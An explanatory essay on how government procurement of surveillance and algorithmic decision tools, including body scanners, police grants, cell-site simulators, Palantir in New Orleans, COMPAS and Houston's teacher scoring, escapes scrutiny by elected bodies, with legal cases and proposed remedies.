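# Government procurement of AI and democratic oversight

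## How governments buy technology and where elected bodies have a say

Procurement is how a public body acquires goods, services or software from an outside supplier. Governments get most of their technology this way, from office laptops to systems that match faces or flag benefit claims for investigation. A legislature would want to debate only a few of these purchases, because they give the state a new power over people. The official who signs the contract may be the only person who decides that the state should have that power.

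Democratic oversight means control by elected bodies and the public, through approval beforehand, open deliberation, or review afterwards with the power to stop the practice. An auditor who can only publish criticism does not exercise this control, but elected members can do so by acting on the criticism.

### Statute, regulation and contract

A legislature can give the state a new capability by passing a statute that authorises it. Members vote on the record, and the statute stands until the legislature changes it. An agency can also make a regulation, using powers that an earlier statute gave it. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* sets out the procedure for United States federal agencies, known as notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a notice of its legal authority and the substance of the proposal, takes and considers written comments, and issues the final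 rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. An official with authority to spend money can sign a contract with a supplier without any of these steps, and the contract binds only the parties who signed it. *Military AI Policy by Contract*, by the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman (2026), contrasts this weakness with the durability and public deliberation of a statute.

Airport body scanners went through all three routes, and the contract came well before the public rule. In 2004 Congress told the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, to "give a high priority to developing, testing, improving, and deploying" equipment that detects non-metallic weapons and explosives. In response, TSA hired private vendors to develop scanners that produced a crude image of the passenger's unclothed body. According to the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling on the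 programme, *Electronic Privacy Information, et al v. DHS, et al* (2011), TSA began using the machines in 2007 as a second check on selected passengers. It tested them as the main check at a few airports in 2009, and early in 2010 decided to use them that way everywhere. By the end of that year it had 486 scanners at 78 airports. More than 30 organisations had asked for a public rulemaking in May 2009, but TSA ignored that request when it answered their other points.

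The judges rejected every privacy and constitutional claim against the scanners but held that TSA should have taken public comments. The agency had argued, roughly, that a broad statute on finding weapons and a broad regulation requiring passengers to clear the checkpoint already covered the new machines. The judges thought this would defeat the purpose of the Act, since any agency with a broad enough mandate could then impose specific requirements on the public without consulting it. They let TSA keep using the scanners because stopping would "severely disrupt an essential security operation". TSA published its proposal in 2013 and its final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), nearly five years after the ruling. In the meantime, Congress passed a law in 2012 requiring software that replaces the passenger's image with a generic outline, and every scanner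 in use has had it since May 2013.

TSA lost because its decision bound passengers at the checkpoint, not because it bought the machines. If an agency buys a tool to search records it already holds, and orders nobody to do anything, a court would probably have much less reason to rule against it.

### The exemption for contracts and grants

Section 553(a)(2) of the Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts" from the section's rulemaking procedure. A federal agency can therefore decide to buy a surveillance system, or give a police department a grant to buy one, without publishing the proposal or hearing from the people the system will monitor.

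The exemption is still law, although the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, called it unwise in 1969 and urged Congress to repeal it. In *Elimination of Certain Exemptions from the APA Rulemaking Requirements*, the Conference argued that rules about grants and contracts can weigh heavily on people outside government. It added that, even after repeal, agencies could still skip public comment wherever it was impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

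Agencies may take public comments even when the law does not require it. In 1971, the Department of Health and Human Services promised to do so for its grants and contracts, but it withdrew the promise in March 2025 with a one-page notice that took effect the same day. The department's *Policy on Adhering to the Text of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) says the 1971 policy went beyond what Congress had required, imposed costs on the department and the public, and made it harder to adapt quickly. The department may still invite comments when it chooses.

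The exemption is limited by a separate provision of the United States Code, *Publication of proposed regulations* (2019). It requires an agency to publish a procurement policy, regulation, procedure or form for at least 30 days of comment if it concerns appropriated funds and has either a significant effect outside the agency or a significant cost for contractors. Officials can waive this requirement for urgent and compelling reasons, but the measure is then temporary and the public comments afterward. The public therefore has a right to comment on a standard clause that will go into thousands of contracts, but not on one agency's decision to buy one product.

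Even for general rules, public comment can come after contracting officers have already started following them. The government's current rewrite of the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts, is an example. It started in 2025 with class deviations, which are approved departures from the regulation for a whole class of contracts. Agencies can use them before any formal rulemaking. According to the law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), virtually all federal agencies had adopted these deviations. By September 2026 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, had opened eight of the twelve formal rulemakings, with 30 days for comment on the latest set.

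### The life of a purchase

A purchase goes through roughly the same stages in a city police department as in a federal ministry, though the names and spending thresholds differ.

| Stage | What happens | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Officials decide that they want a capability and describe it | A legislature or council, if a law requires its approval first; residents, if officials consult them |
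| Funding | Money comes from a budget, a grant or a gift | A legislature or council, through the budget; its hold on outside money is weaker |
| Solicitation or exemption | The agency invites bids, or relies on an exception or an existing contract | Competing suppliers, by protest |
| Award | An authorised official signs | Competing suppliers, by protest; a council, where local rules require a vote |
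| Renewal | The agency extends the contract, sometimes with new functions | A legislature or council, at the next budget or vote; auditors, by reporting on the results |
| Termination | The agency cancels the contract or lets it lapse | A legislature, by banning the use or withdrawing the money; a court, by order; an elected executive, by instruction |

Rival suppliers have the strongest formal right to interrupt a federal purchase. A company that thinks an agency broke the rules of competition can file a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body that works for Congress. A protest generally triggers an automatic stay of the contract, and GAO must decide it within 100 days (Congressional Research Service, 2009). Only an "interested party" can protest, which GAO's *Reference Materials* defines as an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest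 in the award. A resident who objects to face recognition does not qualify. A protest also tests whether the agency ran the competition properly, so a company that wins one may go on to sell the agency the same capability.

Auditors have wider access but usually check for compliance. *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2024), a concept paper from Georgetown University, describes an example involving Login.gov, a federal service that verifies people's identities online. A technical standard called for face recognition in remote checks, but the developers left it out because they doubted its accuracy and fairness. The inspector general, the internal watchdog of the agency that runs the service, reported that Login.gov did not meet the standard. The agency then offered commercial face recognition to other departments, and many of them licensed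 it. The inspector general had acted properly, but as a result more people encountered a contested technology. No elected body in this account considers whether the government should scan faces to verify identity.

Contract renewal gets less attention than the initial award but may matter more. By the time a contract comes up for renewal, staff have arranged their work around the product, and the supplier often controls the technical knowledge needed to replace it. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence lock-in, and note that some contracts include an explicit presumption of renewal. They also describe function creep, in which an agency extends a system to uses that its original safeguards weren't designed for. By its fifth year, a system may be very different from the one a council approved, without the council having voted again.

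### Contracts and the routes around them

A FAR contract comes with default clauses and a settled process for disputes. The government can end the contract for its own convenience or order changes to it, while a contractor that objects typically has to keep performing and claim money afterwards. An Other Transaction agreement (OT) is a federal agreement outside the FAR. The two sides negotiate most of its terms, including those on disputes and termination. Tillipman stresses that nobody can tell whether a promised limit on use is enforceable without knowing which kind of agreement applies.

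In cooperative purchasing, an agency buys under a contract that another public body has already put out to bid, instead of running its own competition. This saves small agencies months of work, but it also removes the public tender that might have alerted a council, a journalist or a rival supplier. A pilot is a trial deployment, often free or cheap, that starts before or instead of a full purchasing decision. By the time anyone asks for a decision, the system is already in use and its supporters have results to show.

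A grant is money that another government or a foundation gives an agency for a stated purpose. Local elected members may not look closely at a product when a grant covers most or all of its cost. Seattle's council approved a surveillance drone for the police without realising what it was approving, in a period when federal grants paid for much local equipment. A gift is money, equipment or a service that a donor gives an agency without a sale. If the duty to seek approval depends on the price, a gift may never trigger it.

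### The claim and the case against it

The claim examined here is that a purchase can settle a policy question that no elected body knowingly decided. The word "knowingly" matters most, because a council may have voted for a budget line or a list of grants without learning that the money would pay for a drone. A purchase settles a question in practice when the agency has the capability, uses it, and would find it hard to give up. The question must also be one of policy, such as whom the police may track or how an agency decides who looks like a fraud. Software can contain answers to such questions, as the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued about machine learning in 2019.

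Some officials deliberately avoid scrutiny by elected members, for instance by splitting an order to stay below the value that needs a vote, or by promising a supplier secrecy. Probably far more often, an official renews a licence for software that has gained a new feature and sees no policy question in it. Both can have the same effect on oversight, but they need different remedies. A duty to notify the council should catch the routine renewals, but an official who intends to evade scrutiny will comply only if someone checks and a breach has consequences.

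Defenders of procurement have a serious argument that it is already democratic, because legislatures vote on the money and voters can remove the presidents, governors and mayors who direct the agencies that spend it. Legislation is also slow, sometimes dangerously so. The scanners fit this account quite well. A Senate committee encouraged TSA to expand their use in June 2008, and in December 2009 a man tried to destroy an airliner with a non-metallic explosive that metal detectors miss. Had TSA waited for its own final rule, it would not have started using the scanners until 2016. A supplier's refusal is no substitute for a vote either, because a company that writes limits into its contract answers to its owners and customers. "Any lawful use" terms let the government use a product for every purpose the law permits, but they at least leave the choice with officials who answer to somebody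 elected.

The strength of the reply depends on what the legislators knew. Appropriators who name a technology and ask for more of it have authorised it in any ordinary sense, even if a committee report is not a statute. The 2004 law is weaker support because, as the D.C. Circuit judges noted, it did not specifically require TSA to deploy body scanners, let alone use them as the main check on every passenger. A general sum for "technology" or "public safety" is weaker support still. The argument from elected executives likewise works only if voters can find out what the executive bought.

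### When a rule counts as a restraint

Many rules are now meant to govern these purchases, but their existence is little evidence that they restrain agencies. A rule restrained a purchase if it blocked, delayed or ended it, or narrowed what the agency got or could do with it. If the agency got the same product on the same date for the same uses, the rule produced only paperwork. Such paperwork can be useful later, for example when a published assessment provides material for a lawsuit or election campaign, but it can also do harm. Cohen and colleagues describe contractors for the US Air Force who had to route satellite data through an outdated component because an official framework required it, and the satellites launched without the software update.

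Some officials never propose a purchase because they expect a council to refuse, and these tests miss such cases because they leave no record. The tests can also overstate a rule's effect if an agency drops a product for lack of money and the decision is attributed to the rule.

The court's order did not block, delay or end the scanner programme. TSA had 486 machines when the case was argued and about 793 when it issued its rule in 2016. The comments led TSA to add a tighter definition and a privacy requirement to the rule, but both came from the law that Congress had passed in 2012. That law narrowed the purchase by allowing body scanning to continue only without a picture of the passenger's body. TSA also removed the scanners that used low-intensity X-rays, one of the two types it had bought, and by 2016 the machines at its checkpoints used millimetre waves.

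## Federal grants, gifts and secrecy agreements, 2001 to 2018

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress offered local police money for equipment to help prevent terrorism. Crump (2016), in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, added up the main grant programmes. From 2003 to 2014, the Department of Homeland Security awarded $9.9 billion through its State Homeland Security Program and $8.4 billion through the Urban Areas Security Initiative, which serves big cities at high risk of attack. Its port security grants came to nearly $2.9 billion, and the Justice Department's largest programme for state and local agencies added nearly $3.8 billion.

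Nobody knows how much of this federal grant money paid for surveillance, because few of the programmes record what equipment the money buys. The Justice Department programme does keep such records, which show that in its 2012 year 371 state and local governments used it to buy video observation equipment, 284 bought undercover surveillance equipment and 113 bought licence plate readers. Crump examined Seattle, Oakland and San Diego, which between them used three federal programmes. None of those programmes required an elected local official to approve the purchase, or anyone to write rules for using the equipment.

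### Seattle, Oakland and San Diego

In 2010, Seattle police spent about $82,500 from a 2008 grant on a drone. The city council had passed an ordinance letting the police chief accept the grant, which provided about $3.6 million to train first responders for terrorist attacks, but the ordinance did not mention a drone. Council members learned of the purchase from the press in 2012, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the federal aviation regulator for its list of authorised drone users. Council member Nick Licata recalled that "we didn't even know we owned drones" until somebody pointed out that they had approved it two years earlier.

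The machine weighed just over two pounds, could fly for about ten minutes and was too loud to follow anyone secretly. Crump doubts that it was much of a threat to civil liberties or much help to the police. But residents were angry about how the police had got it, and an offer to write a policy for its use did not calm them. The mayor ended the programme in February 2013.

At the May 2012 committee meeting where members complained about the drone, the police presented another federal grant, worth nearly $5 million, for a wireless network with thirty cameras. Officials said the cameras would watch port facilities and the shoreline, and the council accepted the money unanimously. The police then put some of the cameras in parts of downtown where many people lived and there were no port facilities. Bruce Harrell, one of the department's allies on the council, objected that members should not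 have to play "a twenty questions game" to learn such things. The mayor kept the network switched off, and it never recovered from news reports in late 2013 that it could track anyone carrying a wi-fi device. By then the council had passed the country's first ordinance requiring council approval before a city department acquires surveillance equipment.

Oakland's officials were more open. In 2009 city staff told the council that they and the port were applying for a federal grant to build a Domain Awareness Center. The center would bring the feeds from existing cameras and sensors into one room, and staff wrote in their memo that it would eventually become a citywide system. In July 2010 they asked a council committee for permission to accept $2.9 million. Nobody asked a question, and the committee approved the request in under two minutes. The full council then passed it as one of 65 items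 on its consent calendar, a list of supposedly uncontroversial business that members approve with a single vote.

In July 2013, staff asked for up to $2 million more. Council member Dan Kalb asked whether the cameras were all on port property, and the city's emergency manager replied that the centre would also take in any cameras the city already had. Kalb asked whether they were at least near the port and got no direct answer. The committee approved the money unanimously. This time some residents had noticed, probably in part because Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency had begun only weeks before. About a dozen people spoke against the centre at the next council meeting, and fifty came to the one after that.

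The council took the money but told staff to write a privacy policy, which they had not done by the following January. In March 2014, with 149 people signed up to speak, a closely divided council restricted the centre to the port. It removed forty traffic cameras and the gunshot detectors that were not near the port, and barred staff from adding new systems or sharing data without the council's consent. A task force of residents then wrote a privacy policy, which the council adopted unanimously in 2015.

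In San Diego, elected officials were further from the decision. A regional data-sharing agency for law enforcement bought the technology. It was part of an association of nineteen local governments better known for planning roads and housing. In 2007 the agency won a $418,000 Justice Department grant to develop face recognition for officers on patrol. An officer photographs someone with a tablet, and within seconds the software shows up to ten possible matches from the area's booking photos. Officers seem to have started using it in 2011. The committee that oversaw the agency had nine law enforcement members and six elected members, but most of the power was held by a subcommittee made up almost entirely of police chiefs and other law enforcement officers. The committee discussed the tool in January 2013, when officers already had it.

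The public learned of the programme that November from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Investigative Reporting, when 25 agencies were already using it. Members of the association's board said they had been only vaguely aware of it. One member, county supervisor Ron Roberts, complained that such things were "buried in the budgets". A review proposed giving elected members a majority of one on the committee, but the police chiefs secured equal numbers instead.

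The board began approving the agency's grant applications, and in 2015 it adopted a policy for face recognition. Officers had apparently been free to photograph anyone they stopped, or anyone who agreed to it. The policy limited use of the tool to people who could not identify themselves and people detained on reasonable suspicion who had no credible identification. It also required officers to delete the photos within a day. Use of the tool still grew, and by February 2015 it had about 800 registered users.

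### Why grant money weakens local control

If a police department wants to buy cameras with the city's own money, it has to compete for that money with libraries, road repairs and police overtime. Council members then have a reason to ask what the cameras are for and whether they work. A grant removes that competition, which gives them less reason to ask. Seattle's council had already learned in 2008 that its budget restrictions had little effect when other money was available. After it barred the use of certain funds for cameras in parks, the police used money from another source to install three in a park without telling the council.

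The timing of a grant also works against the council. Oakland's staff sent their memo three days before the federal deadline, and it was for information only. By the time the council voted, the federal government had already awarded the money for a particular project, so members could no longer ask for a different one and could only accept the money or lose it. Libby Schaaf, a council member who later became mayor, argued for the second Oakland grant partly by saying that delay might cost the city the money.

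Accepting a grant also looks like routine business, which is how the Oakland centre ended up on a consent calendar. The paperwork makes oversight harder because it describes the funder's purpose, and the police may have others. In 2013 the council of Tacoma, Washington, accepted about $190,000 in port security money to upgrade an unnamed device that was supposed to help detect improvised explosives. The device was a cell-site simulator, which locates mobile phones. According to records obtained by a privacy advocate, the police had used it 168 times, in cases ranging from murder to the theft of a city laptop, but never to find an explosive.

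When residents do object, it is hard to say which government made the choice. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not order state and local officials to carry out a federal programme, but may offer them money to do so. Part of its reasoning is that grants keep responsibility clear, since residents can have their officials turn the money down. Crump doubts that this reasoning fits the three cities. Congress paid for surveillance equipment without asking anyone to consider how long to keep the data or whom to share it with. The police took the money without considering these questions, and councils approved equipment they barely understood.

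Brian Galle, a legal scholar whom Crump cites, sees no confusion here. Galle argues that both sides must agree to a contract, so voters should punish local officials for a bad deal with Congress just as they would for a bad deal with a refuse collector. This seems right about a council that knew what it was buying, and even a badly informed council could have insisted on seeing a policy first. But voters can't punish officials for a deal they haven't heard of. It also doesn't help much that Congress, an elected body, approved the spending, because it voted for protection against terrorism. Terrorism is so rare that the police were bound to use most of the equipment for ordinary crime.

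In Oakland, staff volunteered much of the information that Seattle's ordinance now requires, but council members did not understand the plan's implications. Telling them earlier would not have been enough. Crump therefore wants federal agencies to make local approval a condition of the grant and to require a written assessment of the technology and a policy for its use. The federal government already requires privacy policies from the intelligence-sharing "fusion centers" it funds.

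It is much harder to say how often this happens. Crump picked the three cities because a lot of information was available about them, and in each one a news outlet or non-profit had already caught an agency acquiring something without consultation. Crump warns that cases chosen this way cannot support causal claims. They show that a council can vote for a grant without knowing what it will buy, but they can't be used to estimate how many of the 371 governments that bought video equipment in a single year held a proper debate first, or how many bought it quietly and were never found out. They probably also make exposure look more effective than it usually is, since few cities have activists like Oakland's, who sat through dozens of meetings on one privacy policy. The broadest evidence is a 2014 White House review of federal support for police equipment, which found that local elected officials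 "are frequently not involved in the decision-making". That finding gives no number, and the review covered weapons and vehicles as well as surveillance.

### Secrecy agreements for phone trackers

Police departments signed agreements not to tell councils about cell-site simulators, whereas councils were mostly uninformed about grants because nobody had to tell them. A cell-site simulator, often called a stingray after a model made by the Harris Corporation, is about the size of a suitcase and imitates a mobile phone tower. Phones constantly look for a tower to connect to, so every phone in range connects to the device and transmits its identifying number. Police can use it to list the phones in a particular place, or to find a phone whose number they already know, sometimes to within two metres.

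Joh (2017), in *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing*, traces the secrecy to how Harris brought the product to market. The company needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio equipment, and asked it to keep information about the devices confidential. Harris proposed two conditions, which the commission accepted: the company would sell only to law enforcement and public safety agencies, and state and local agencies would have to coordinate with the FBI before acquiring or using a device. In practice, coordinating with the FBI meant signing a non-disclosure agreement.

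Baltimore's police signed their secrecy agreement with the FBI in 2011. They promised not to disclose anything about the technology, including in court, without the FBI's written approval. They also promised that, if the FBI asked, they would seek to have a criminal case dismissed rather than reveal how they had used the device. Tucson made a similar promise of secrecy directly to Harris.

Police and prosecutors kept to these terms even when doing so weakened their cases. In St. Louis, prosecutors dropped more than a dozen charges against three robbery suspects the day before an officer was due to answer questions about the device, though they denied any connection. In Florida, an email between two police departments advised officers to write that they had "received information from a confidential source". When a Baltimore detective refused to explain how police had traced a phone, the judge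 replied, "You don't have a nondisclosure agreement with the court", and prosecutors withdrew the evidence. Another detective testified in 2015 that the Baltimore department had used the technology 4,300 times since 2007.

Joh holds Harris most responsible for how long the courts went without considering whether police needed a warrant. The evidence fits shared responsibility better. Harris asked for the conditions and had a commercial interest in them, but a federal regulator granted them, and the Baltimore agreement gave the FBI, not the company, the power to have a case dropped. The distinction matters because a city can't remove a federally imposed condition by bargaining harder with its supplier.

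Joh's wider argument, that a supplier's commercial choices can become police policy, works better for body cameras. Taser International had about three quarters of the American market by 2016. In September of that year, police in Charlotte, North Carolina, shot and killed Keith Lamont Scott. A uniformed officer switched on his camera late. The camera had automatically saved the previous thirty seconds, but without sound, so nobody could check what the officers had said to Scott before they fired. The design team that chose not to save sound had made a decision about police accountability. Taser also helped departments avoid competitive bidding. One of its representatives pointed officials in Richmond, Virginia, to an exemption in the state's purchasing rules for goods with only one practical source, and the police later signed a $2.4 million contract without taking bids.

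The secrecy about phone trackers ended because people outside government kept asking about them. Journalists, civil liberties groups and at least one private citizen filed public records requests around the country and published the agreements they received, which were very similar. Defence lawyers grew suspicious of vague phrases in police reports. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) identified 71 agencies in 24 states and the District of Columbia that owned the devices, and thought the true number was far higher. There is therefore much better evidence that this secrecy was widespread than that uninformed votes on grants were.

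Two senators pressed the Justice Department about the news reports. In September 2015 the department announced that its own agents, even when helping local police, would need a warrant to use the devices except in emergencies. By early 2017 at least five states had passed warrant laws of their own. In *State v. Andrews* (2016), a Maryland appeals court threw out evidence that Baltimore police had found by tracking a suspect's phone. The police had obtained only an order for recording dialled numbers, which requires much weaker grounds than a warrant, and their application had not mentioned the simulator. The judges wrote that such secrecy "obstructs the court's ability to make the necessary constitutional appraisal". These changes limited what police could do with the devices and brought judges back into the decision to use them, but did not give city councils a vote on buying them.

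### A gift to the New Orleans police

In February 2012 Mayor Mitch Landrieu of New Orleans signed an agreement giving the city free use of a data-analysis platform made by Palantir, a company that has also worked for the Pentagon and, more recently, for immigration enforcement. The political consultant James Carville, who became a paid adviser to Palantir, had suggested New Orleans as a place for the company's charitable work. The city had extended the agreement three times by February 2018, when the journalist Ali Winston revealed it in The Verge, in an investigation also published by Type Investigations (2018). The city council's president, Jason Williams, and the chair of its criminal justice committee, Susan Guidry, both said they had never heard of the agreement.

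Landrieu's office replied that the agreement had not needed the council's approval because no money changed hands, according to *Controversial Policing Software Draws Criticism in New Orleans*, a local newspaper report reprinted by Government Technology. The council might not have had a vote even on a paid contract, since New Orleans gives its mayor control over police contracts. But a purchase would probably have appeared in a budget that members read, because licences and support for this kind of software can cost millions of dollars a year.

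Palantir also benefited from the gift by gaining access to city data, which it used to train crime-forecasting software. Its sales staff later cited results in New Orleans when they offered Chicago's police a $3 million package, but Chicago did not buy it.

Officials disputed how much the police had relied on the software. Winston reported that analysts used it to map connections between people and drew up a list of about 3,900 residents at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The police then used the list to choose people for meetings where officials offered help and threatened prosecution. City officials told the local press that the software mainly let analysts search records across several databases, and a former analyst said little had come of the risk assessments.

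The dates support the officials on one point, because the first analyst to use Palantir extensively arrived in August 2013, after prosecutors had brought two of the best-known gang indictments. But The Lens' *Months after end of ‘predictive policing’ contract* (2018) found that a presentation the same analyst co-wrote had called the software an "integral part of the investigative process". It remains unclear how much the software mattered to policing, but nobody disputed that the council had been left out.

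Palantir reached the Los Angeles police by a similar route, through the Los Angeles Police Foundation, a non-profit that supports the department. A foundation can buy a product and give it to the police without the city running a competition or approving any spending. As with grants, these examples show only that the route exists. Public bodies' purchasing records would be a poor guide to how common it is, because they may omit gifts.

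Two weeks after Winston's article, Landrieu's office said that it would not renew the agreement (Type Investigations, *New Orleans Ends Its Palantir Predictive Policing Program*, 2018). The publicity probably contributed but may not have been decisive. The last extension had run out a few days before the article appeared, and the only analyst still working with the software had left in January and not been replaced. A man convicted of racketeering asked a judge to reopen his case because prosecutors had never mentioned Palantir to the defence. The district attorney's office said that the software had played no part in the prosecution.

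The next mayor, LaToya Cantrell, kept a promise not to bring Palantir back. But by October 2018, her administration was quietly planning another tool to identify about 2,000 high-risk residents, this time to offer them social services. Documents that The Lens obtained show that the former Palantir analyst had a leading role. The criminologist the city had asked to design the tool suggested meeting with residents first, "rather than repeat Palantir". A volunteer on the mayor's advisory group replied that this sounded "VERY time intensive and painful", and the mayor's director of strategic initiatives agreed that they probably couldn't manage it.

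## Decision software bought as an ordinary product, 2011 to 2022

Police in New Orleans could ignore the names on their list, but in the same years other public bodies bought software whose scores were used in deciding prison sentences, dismissals and cuts in home care. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) cites Senator Gary Peters, who told a 2023 hearing that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. The share is probably higher for states and cities, which have fewer specialists of their own.

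### How a purchase makes policy

In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue that agencies hand policy decisions to vendors when they buy such software. They begin with the choices every designer of predictive software must make, such as what to predict, which data to learn from, and how sure the software must be before it flags somebody. These choices have no purely technical answer. A tool for predicting crime can't learn from all crimes, because nobody observes them all, so designers use arrests. Research suggests that police are more likely to arrest black people than white people for the same behaviour, and the tool will treat part of that difference as a difference in risk.

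A default setting can be a policy choice. Amazon sold police a face-matching service, Rekognition, that reported matches at 80% confidence unless the customer changed the setting. Amazon recommended at least 99% for many police uses in its manual. When the ACLU tested the service at the default setting, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people who had been arrested. A department that keeps the default accepts more false matches in return for fewer missed ones, perhaps without knowing it had a choice.

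Other assumptions are harder to spot. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture stopped several shops that served East African Muslims from accepting food stamps, because its software had found suspicious patterns such as large purchases minutes apart and totals in whole dollars. A reporter found innocent explanations: women without cars shopped together, bought weeks of meat at once, sometimes a whole goat, and ordered it by the dollar instead of the pound. The software's designers had in effect assumed that honest shoppers everywhere behave alike.

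Purchasing officials rarely examine such assumptions. The rules they follow are meant to control price and keep bidding fair and competitive. Agency staff often can't judge the software, the vendor may refuse to show how it works, and federal law exempts contracts from public rulemaking. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public records requests about six algorithmic programmes to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both the algorithm and the details of its development. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the software was supposed to solve.

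Administrative law would require officials to give reasons if they made the same choices themselves. A federal court can set aside a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" when the agency did not examine the relevant facts and explain its choice. The agency must sometimes also take public comments. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), the board had issued a table that set a prisoner's likely time in prison from the severity of the offence and a calculated score. The board called this a general statement of policy, but the D.C. Circuit held that the public should have had a chance to comment, because the arithmetic left so little room for judgement. Mulligan and Bamberger think that a purchased risk score can limit officials' discretion in the same way. They would require a reasoned public decision wherever software limits later discretion through choices that neither the statute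 nor science determines. This duty would mostly not apply to software that manages supplies or guards a network.

The parole case is a good precedent for federal agencies, but the federal Act does not bind states and cities, which bought most of the systems that ended up in court. The precedent also fits less well when officials can disregard a score. That freedom may make little difference in practice, since some jurisdictions require a judge who departs from a risk score to justify it on the record. The Department of Housing and Urban Development provides a recent federal example. In 2025 it received an AI tool built on Google's Gemini to help it cut regulations, and according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA*, staff who disagreed with the tool's suggestions had to explain why in writing.

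### How a sentencing tool treats men and women

Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, a risk assessment tool from the company Northpointe. Wisconsin's corrections department chose it for statewide use in 2012. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce separate scores, from one to ten, for the risk of pretrial misconduct, any new crime and a new violent crime. The department wanted the tool for decisions about supervision and treatment, but judges began to see the scores before sentencing.

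Men reoffend more often than women on average, and a designer can account for this in different ways. If the software counts being male as a risk factor, a man gets a higher score than a woman with the same record. If it omits that factor and ranks each person only against others of the same sex, the man tends to get the lower score, because he is compared with a riskier group. The designer's choice can therefore determine whether the man or the woman looks more dangerous to a judge.

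Nobody in the Wisconsin litigation could establish how COMPAS used gender. Eric Loomis, the defendant, argued that it treated gender as a cause of crime. The state replied that it compared each offender with a group of the same gender. In 2017 the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the US Supreme Court, told the justices that the use of gender at sentencing was "a serious constitutional question". But he advised them not to take the case because it was unclear what COMPAS did with gender, and they declined to hear it. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had ever discussed the matter, and concluded that it left the decision to Northpointe. The lack of records doesn't prove that no discussion took place, but if the state had made a deliberate choice, it could presumably have described that choice in court.

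### Visible choices and contestable design

Mulligan and Bamberger want "political visibility", meaning that the public can see that a technical choice is also a policy choice, and can see how and why officials made it. Publishing the source code would not be enough. Under their proposal, agencies would publish impact assessments, written with experts' help, that analyze a system's likely effects and safeguards. People could also try simulations that show how different definitions of fairness change the results. Agencies would get expertise from shared federal teams such as 18F and the US Digital Service. That part of the plan is now out of date, because in 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F and turned the Digital Service into the Department of Government Efficiency.

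Their other remedy is "contestable design". Staff would see the settings that involve value judgements, and could question and adjust the system while using it. HunchLab, a product that predicts where crime will happen, lets each community decide how much more it matters to prevent a murder than a burglary. The software would also show how uncertain its results are and sometimes hand a task back to a person, because people who rely on a machine stop checking it. Radiologists, for example, look closely at scans that software has marked as cancerous but rarely at those marked normal, so they miss nearly all the cancers that the software missed.

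The allocation of donated organs suggests that policy choices can stay public even when a contractor supplies the allocation software. The network's board sets the policy with help from expert committees, the health secretary publishes significant proposals, and anyone can look up the factors and their weights. Such efforts can easily fail, as one did in New York City. In 2018 the city created a task force to recommend how to review its automated decision systems, but two members testified a year later that the city had not identified any of these systems to them.

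### Wisconsin adds a warning

Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The corrections department warned in its report that the scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nonetheless mentioned them when he ruled out probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

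Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose calculation was a trade secret. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), writing for the state's supreme court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, answered that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. He could check the 21 listed answers about his past, such as how many times police had arrested him, and correct any that were wrong. But he could not find out how much each answer counted or whether Northpointe had weighed them sensibly.

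The court upheld the sentence, partly because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. It barred judges from using scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. It also required any report with COMPAS scores to warn that the method is secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies have found possible bias against minorities, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. A report to the state had stressed the need for that validation, and a buyer could have insisted on it before using the scores.

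Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". Lawyers for both sides had few answers about how it worked, and her colleagues had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief. A trial judge with less time would probably struggle to make good use of a paragraph of warnings. The ruling narrowed what judges could do with the scores, but the state continued to use the product and Northpointe kept its method secret. The vendor treated the ruling as an endorsement. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* is subtitled "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing".

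### Houston's teachers

The Houston school district licensed software from SAS to measure how much each teacher added to pupils' progress. The software compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the state average and sorted teachers into five grades. From 2012 to 2014, pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it judged head teachers partly on their progress towards that goal. Each year for three years, the district "exited" between 20% and 25% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

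SAS refused to show its calculations to either the teachers or the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that the district neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them despite having much more access than any teacher. According to the district's own guidance, correcting one teacher's score required paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. A teacher facing dismissal would therefore have needed the data behind all the scores to be certain that her own was correct.

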